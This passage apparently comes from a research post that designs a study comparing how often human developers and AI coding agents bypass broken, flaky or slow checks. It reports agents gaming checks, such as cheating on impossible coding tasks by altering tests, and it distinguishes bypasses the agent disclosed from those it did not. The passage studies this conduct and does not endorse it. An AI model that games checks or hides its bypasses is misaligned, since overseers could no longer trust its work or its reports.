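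Many baselines also rely on very few people. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build working agents, two people attempted each task. If two people attempt a ticket and neither bypasses the check, the true bypass rate could still be as high as 78%. The *AppSci-Bench* participants could also use Claude Code, so their results aren't a baseline for people working without AI.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. Small changes are unavoidable. Hui and colleagues, for instance, removed the sentence "You are a helpful agent" from the instructions for people in their copyright study. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had people work on most of the longer tasks in the same software environment as the agents.

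*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and much of it applies here. Researchers who follow it describe how they recruited people, how they got them to perform at their best, and how the human test differed from the AI's. They also state what result would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they registered this in advance. A study of bypasses should also report how many developers refused to take part or dropped out.

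### METR's trials of developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised METR trial with 16 developers. The developers listed real tasks from projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each one. Over 246 tasks, they took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to take 24% less time. That result is now mostly of historical interest because the tools date from early 2025. But it is still worth copying how the trial had developers define the tasks before the coin flip, which prevented them from saving the easy ones for one condition.

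The trial also contains a small human baseline. It banned AI on some tasks, and breaking that written instruction counts as a bypass. Becker and colleagues examined 54 screen recordings of those tasks and found that developers had used AI in three (6%; 95% confidence interval about 2% to 15%), at least once apparently by accident. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers excluded the work of a developer they had dropped for widespread cheating. The others knew they were recording themselves, which probably made them more careful.

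METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why its results were unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

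The same selection could distort a study of bypasses. Developers who still agree to work without AI may be unusually patient, and the tasks that others hold back may be the tedious ones on which a bypass is most tempting. Either effect would make the measured human bypass rate too low.

METR's proposed remedies include giving everyone a fixed task, assigning whole developers to one condition, and running shorter, better-paid experiments. It has since tried the first two in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which gave every participant eight hours to speed up the same script and randomly assigned each person to one of two AI models. In a study of bypasses, fixed tickets would also stop developers from choosing their own tasks, but some developers would still refuse to take part. Working without AI is becoming unusual, so a group of developers who use it as usual would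 be worth adding if the budget allows.

### Tickets, tools and instructions

The researchers make private copies of ten open-source repositories and write 60 new tickets, each about an hour's work. They use copies because the projects' maintainers haven't agreed to receive planted faults. New tickets also can't have appeared in a model's training data. Each ticket comes in two versions. In one, all the checks work. In the other, one check has a problem:

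- A test contradicts the ticket, as in an impossible task, so correct code fails it.
- A test is faulty and fails at random about half the time, whatever the code does.
- The required test suite takes three hours to run.

Participants bypass the slow test suite if they submit code as tested without running the tests. When a test fails at random, they may rerun it until it passes, and the researchers have to decide beforehand whether that counts as a bypass. The simplest rule is to allow reruns for both groups and record them separately.

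Each developer gets 12 tickets in random order, and four of them have a problem. Other developers get versions of those four without the problem, to measure how often people bypass a check that works. A third is probably a higher share of problem tickets than most developers are used to, but a lower share would require many more hours of work for the same information.

A pilot should confirm that the tickets tempt at least some participants to take shortcuts. In the first workplace dilemmas written for *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, models chose the shortcut in only 2 of 136 answers, so the researchers had to make the shortcuts less clear-cut. Participants should also work on the tickets rather than only say what they would do. In the final version of the study, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in a dilemma, but it cheated on 86% of its impossible coding tasks.

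Agents and developers need the same permissions. Both can edit tests and configuration files and skip hooks, but neither can merge into the main branch. *CheatBench* found that tool permissions, the wording of the task, the grader's behaviour and the harness all affect how much cheating researchers measure. Each agent should therefore run in the harness its users normally have, and ideally in a second one. Both groups get offline documentation but no internet access, which also blocks AI tools on the developers' machines, though not on their phones.

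Developers also need time to learn the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own repositories. Someone lost in unfamiliar code may bypass a check out of frustration. The researchers should pay developers for half a day of preparation and give developers and agents the same guides to each project.

The researchers instruct a random half of the developers not to change, disable or work around the checks, and give the other half no instruction about this. Each developer stays in the same condition for all 12 tickets, because someone who has read the instruction on one ticket will remember it on the next. Agents start each ticket in a new session, so the researchers can assign the instruction separately for each run.

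In both conditions, anyone can mark a ticket as blocked and explain why. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents a similar option, but labelled a submission "accepted" only if it passed all the visible tests, including a false one, so an agent that submitted correct code was "rejected". In a fair baseline, a justified report that a ticket is blocked should count as finished work, and both groups should read this in the introduction.

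The rule should not state whether the ticket or the test takes priority. When *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* added one sentence giving the specification priority, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 episodes, although five of them had cheated without it. Such a sentence could prevent cheating by both humans and agents, leaving no difference to measure. It is better to test it separately, starting with agents because their runs are cheap. In that study, 240 episodes on small tasks cost $20.56, or about nine cents each.

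Pay is harder to match. Becker and colleagues paid by the hour because they worried that a bonus per finished task would lead developers to lower their standards. Kwa and colleagues paid bonuses for success and speed. Hourly pay would remove much of the temptation to skip the slow test suite, since a developer paid $150 an hour would earn $450 for waiting three hours. A flat fee of $150 per ticket would preserve the temptation to save time, and paying it for either a solution or a justified report that the ticket is blocked would mean developers lose no money by reporting honestly. Reviewers would return unjustified reports, so nobody could earn the fee by calling every ticket blocked.

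### Scoring the attempts

Software records the commands and file changes of both groups, and raters who don't know the author score the submitted work.

| Outcome | What the raters find |
|---|---|
| Solved | The code does what the ticket asks and passes the checks without a bypass |
| Bypassed and disclosed | The work contains a bypass, and the author mentions it in the final message or the commit |
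| Bypassed and undisclosed | The work contains a bypass, and the author doesn't mention it |
| Reported | The author leaves the check alone and explains the problem |
| None of these | The author gives up, runs out of time or submits wrong code without a bypass |

The denominator of the bypass rate has to include attempts that developers abandoned. In METR's first trial, developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard. Excluding such attempts from a study of bypasses would remove many of the cases in which a check caused trouble.

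Missing data can easily create more uncertainty than the size of the difference between the groups. Suppose developers make 1,000 attempts, but 100 are lost because people leave the study. If 45 of the other 900 contain a bypass, the observed rate is 5%. The rate for all 1,000 could be from 4.5%, if none of the lost attempts contained a bypass, to 14.5%, if all of them did.

Raters should read the messages rather than search them for keywords. In the study of 44 model versions, the keyword search missed most of the disclosures in episodes with a bypass but far fewer in honest episodes. It found disclosures in 73% of the honest episodes, while Ozer and colleagues put the true share at about 83%. The error might differ again for developers, whose messages tend to be shorter.

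### What can't be made equal

Developers who disable a test at work may lose their colleagues' trust or even their jobs, while those who keep reporting problems may look slow. Both risks are much smaller for contractors in a study, and an agent has no job to lose. Researchers could offer further work to contractors who do well, provided the offer is real. It's hard to guess whether this would raise or lower the bypass rate, since it rewards both care and speed.

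A time limit that an agent never reaches could still force a developer to rush, so the limit should be long enough that almost everyone in the pilot can finish without bypassing checks. Running the slow test suite also means a three-hour wait for a developer. The wait doesn't burden an agent, but some harnesses may stop a long command early, so the researchers need to raise the harness's time limit for commands to let the agent run the whole suite.

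People also get tired. In METR's first trial, developers chose the order of their tasks, and Becker and colleagues couldn't rule out that the developers did one kind of task when they had more energy. A random order prevents this, and comparing early with late tickets shows how much fatigue matters. An agent that starts a new session for every ticket doesn't tire, but it can't remember the previous tickets, which may affect its behaviour. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, models chose between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later. A sentence about being under pressure made their choices 2.8 times as impatient in a new conversation, but 12.6 times as impatient when the sentence followed an earlier answer. Some agents should therefore work through all 12 tickets in one session, as the developers do.

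Enforcing the ban on AI can distort how often people bypass checks. Kwa and colleagues recorded people's screens and audio to prevent cheating, but recording would probably also discourage bypasses. Participants in METR's first trial knew what it was about, and several said the trial had sometimes led them to use AI more than was useful. One solution is to record the screens of a random half of the developers and compare how often each half bypasses checks. Telling agents that a human auditor would review every file change had no reliable effect in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. If people respond more strongly to being watched, a study that records everyone will make agents look worse relative to humans than they are in ordinary work.

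Developers and agents may also suspect that they are being tested. After the last ticket, researchers should ask the developers what they think the study was about before telling them its real purpose. They can search the agents' trajectories for similar suspicions. The people who notice a planted fault may also be the most careful, so researchers should report the results both with and without those who suspected a test, rather than simply excluding them.

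### Consent and debriefing

Developers might behave differently if they knew the study was about bypassing checks, so the researchers need to withhold that until the end. An ethics committee should approve this first. The consent form can truthfully describe a study of how developers and AI agents handle tickets, list everything the software records, and state that the researchers will explain some of the purpose only afterwards. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social games, includes two other safeguards, letting participants stop at any time and giving them an explanation at the end.

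In the debriefing, the researchers should explain which checks had planted problems and why, and say that bypassing a check was sometimes reasonable. They should then ask again for permission to use the data. People who bypassed a check may be more likely to refuse, so the study should report how many people withdrew in each condition and calculate the highest and lowest possible bypass rates, as for other missing attempts.

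A record of bypasses could harm a developer's career. The researchers should separate names from the data early and share nothing with employers or hiring platforms. They should also pay everyone in full, as METR did even for the developer it dropped for cheating. Screen recordings can show passwords or private messages, so they shouldn't be published with the rest of the data.

### How many developers?

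The number of attempts depends on the difference the study should detect. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation is:

attempts per group ≈ 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's *power*) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The formula gives 432 attempts per group for rates of 10% and 5%, and about 2,300 for rates of 2% and 1%. These totals include only attempts at tickets with a problem, since the other tickets give little reason to bypass anything.

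These figures assume that every attempt is independent, but attempts by the same developer aren't. Someone who disables one inconvenient test is more likely to disable the next. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this. It is 0 if knowing who made an attempt doesn't help to predict a bypass, and 1 if every developer either always or never bypasses checks. With *m* problem tickets per developer, the number of attempts has to be multiplied by:

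1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

If each developer gets ten problem tickets and the ICC is 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which raises the 435 attempts to about 1,220, from 122 developers. Nobody has measured the ICC for bypasses among professionals, so 0.2 is an assumption to check in the pilot.

In the table below, a third of the tickets have a problem and each ticket takes an hour.

| Problem tickets per developer | Developers | Attempts at problem tickets | Hours on all tickets |
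|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 435 | 1,305 |
| 4 | 174 | 696 | 2,088 |
| 10 | 122 | 1,220 | 3,660 |
| 20 | 105 | 2,100 | 6,300 |

Going from ten problem tickets each to 20 reduces the number of developers needed by only 17 and adds 2,640 hours of work. Four problem tickets each is a reasonable compromise, and requires 174 developers. At $150 per ticket, they would cost about $313,000, plus their preparation time. Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours of human work, so a study of about this many hours has been done before, but 174 developers is three times as many as in METR's second trial.

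Agent attempts are cheap, so the two groups needn't be the same size. With four agent attempts for every human one, 88 developers would be enough if people have the 5% rate and agents the 10% rate, or 128 if the rates are reversed. The study would need more developers if the extra agent attempts are mostly reruns of the same tickets.

These numbers are for one comparison between agents and developers, with both instructions combined. Comparing the groups separately under each instruction would take twice as many developers. Testing whether the rule lowers one group's rate by more percentage points than the other's would take about four times as many attempts as detecting an overall gap of the same size.

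### Why repeated runs aren't independent developers

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* counts each session that submitted work as one agent, for a total of 20,111 agents from six models. This makes sense for studying how cheating spreads between sessions, but the sessions don't represent AI agents in general the way 20,111 developers could represent developers.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* ran five models 120 times each in its main experiment. Two never cheated, and the others cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of episodes. These rates imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.6, so the 600 episodes give only about as much information as eight independent ones about the average rate across all comparable models. More runs of the same five models would hardly improve that estimate.

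A claim about one named model in one harness is more realistic. Repeated runs then tell us more about that model, but they can't replace a variety of tickets. Suppose an agent attempts 20 problem tickets eight times each, bypasses the check every time on two of them, and never does so on the other 18. Its bypass rate is 10%. Treating the 160 runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 16%. But every rerun of a ticket gave the same result, so there are effectively only 20 independent observations, and the interval should be about 3% to 30%.

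Kwa and colleagues handled this problem with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. They repeatedly drew random samples of task families, then of tasks within those families, then of runs within those tasks, and recalculated the result each time. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty from all three sources. A study of bypasses could resample tickets and runs for the agents, and tickets and developers for the people.

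### Testing whether agents are "no worse than people"

To claim that agents are as careful as developers, researchers have to choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest difference (agents' bypass rate minus developers' rate) that they would still consider unimportant. They can make the claim only if the whole 95% confidence interval for that difference lies below the margin. A result that isn't statistically significant isn't enough, because a small study could miss a large difference.

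The margin should reflect the harm a bypass can do. If developers bypass 5% of the problem checks, a margin of five percentage points would let agents bypass them twice as often and still count as "no worse". A margin of three points is stricter but needs a larger study. If both true rates are 5%, each group needs about 830 independent attempts for an 80% chance of showing that agents are no worse by that margin. With four problem tickets per developer and an ICC of 0.2, that means 332 developers. A margin of one point would need about 7,500 independent attempts per group. The margin should also shrink if the pilot finds a much lower human rate, because three points would be far too generous if developers bypassed only 1% of the checks.

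Before collecting data, the researchers should register the margin, the exact model versions, the scoring rules, the treatment of missing attempts and a single main comparison. Testing five agents under two instructions gives ten comparisons. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% significance level would be 40%. A separate margin for undisclosed bypasses would also be useful, since reviewers can't easily correct them.

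Suppose the study has 830 independent attempts per group and finds a rate of 6% for agents and 5% for developers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero and also extends past the three-point margin, the study hasn't shown either that agents are worse or that they are no worse. If the agents' rate were 5.5%, the interval would end at about 2.6 points, which would support the claim that agents are no worse within that margin.
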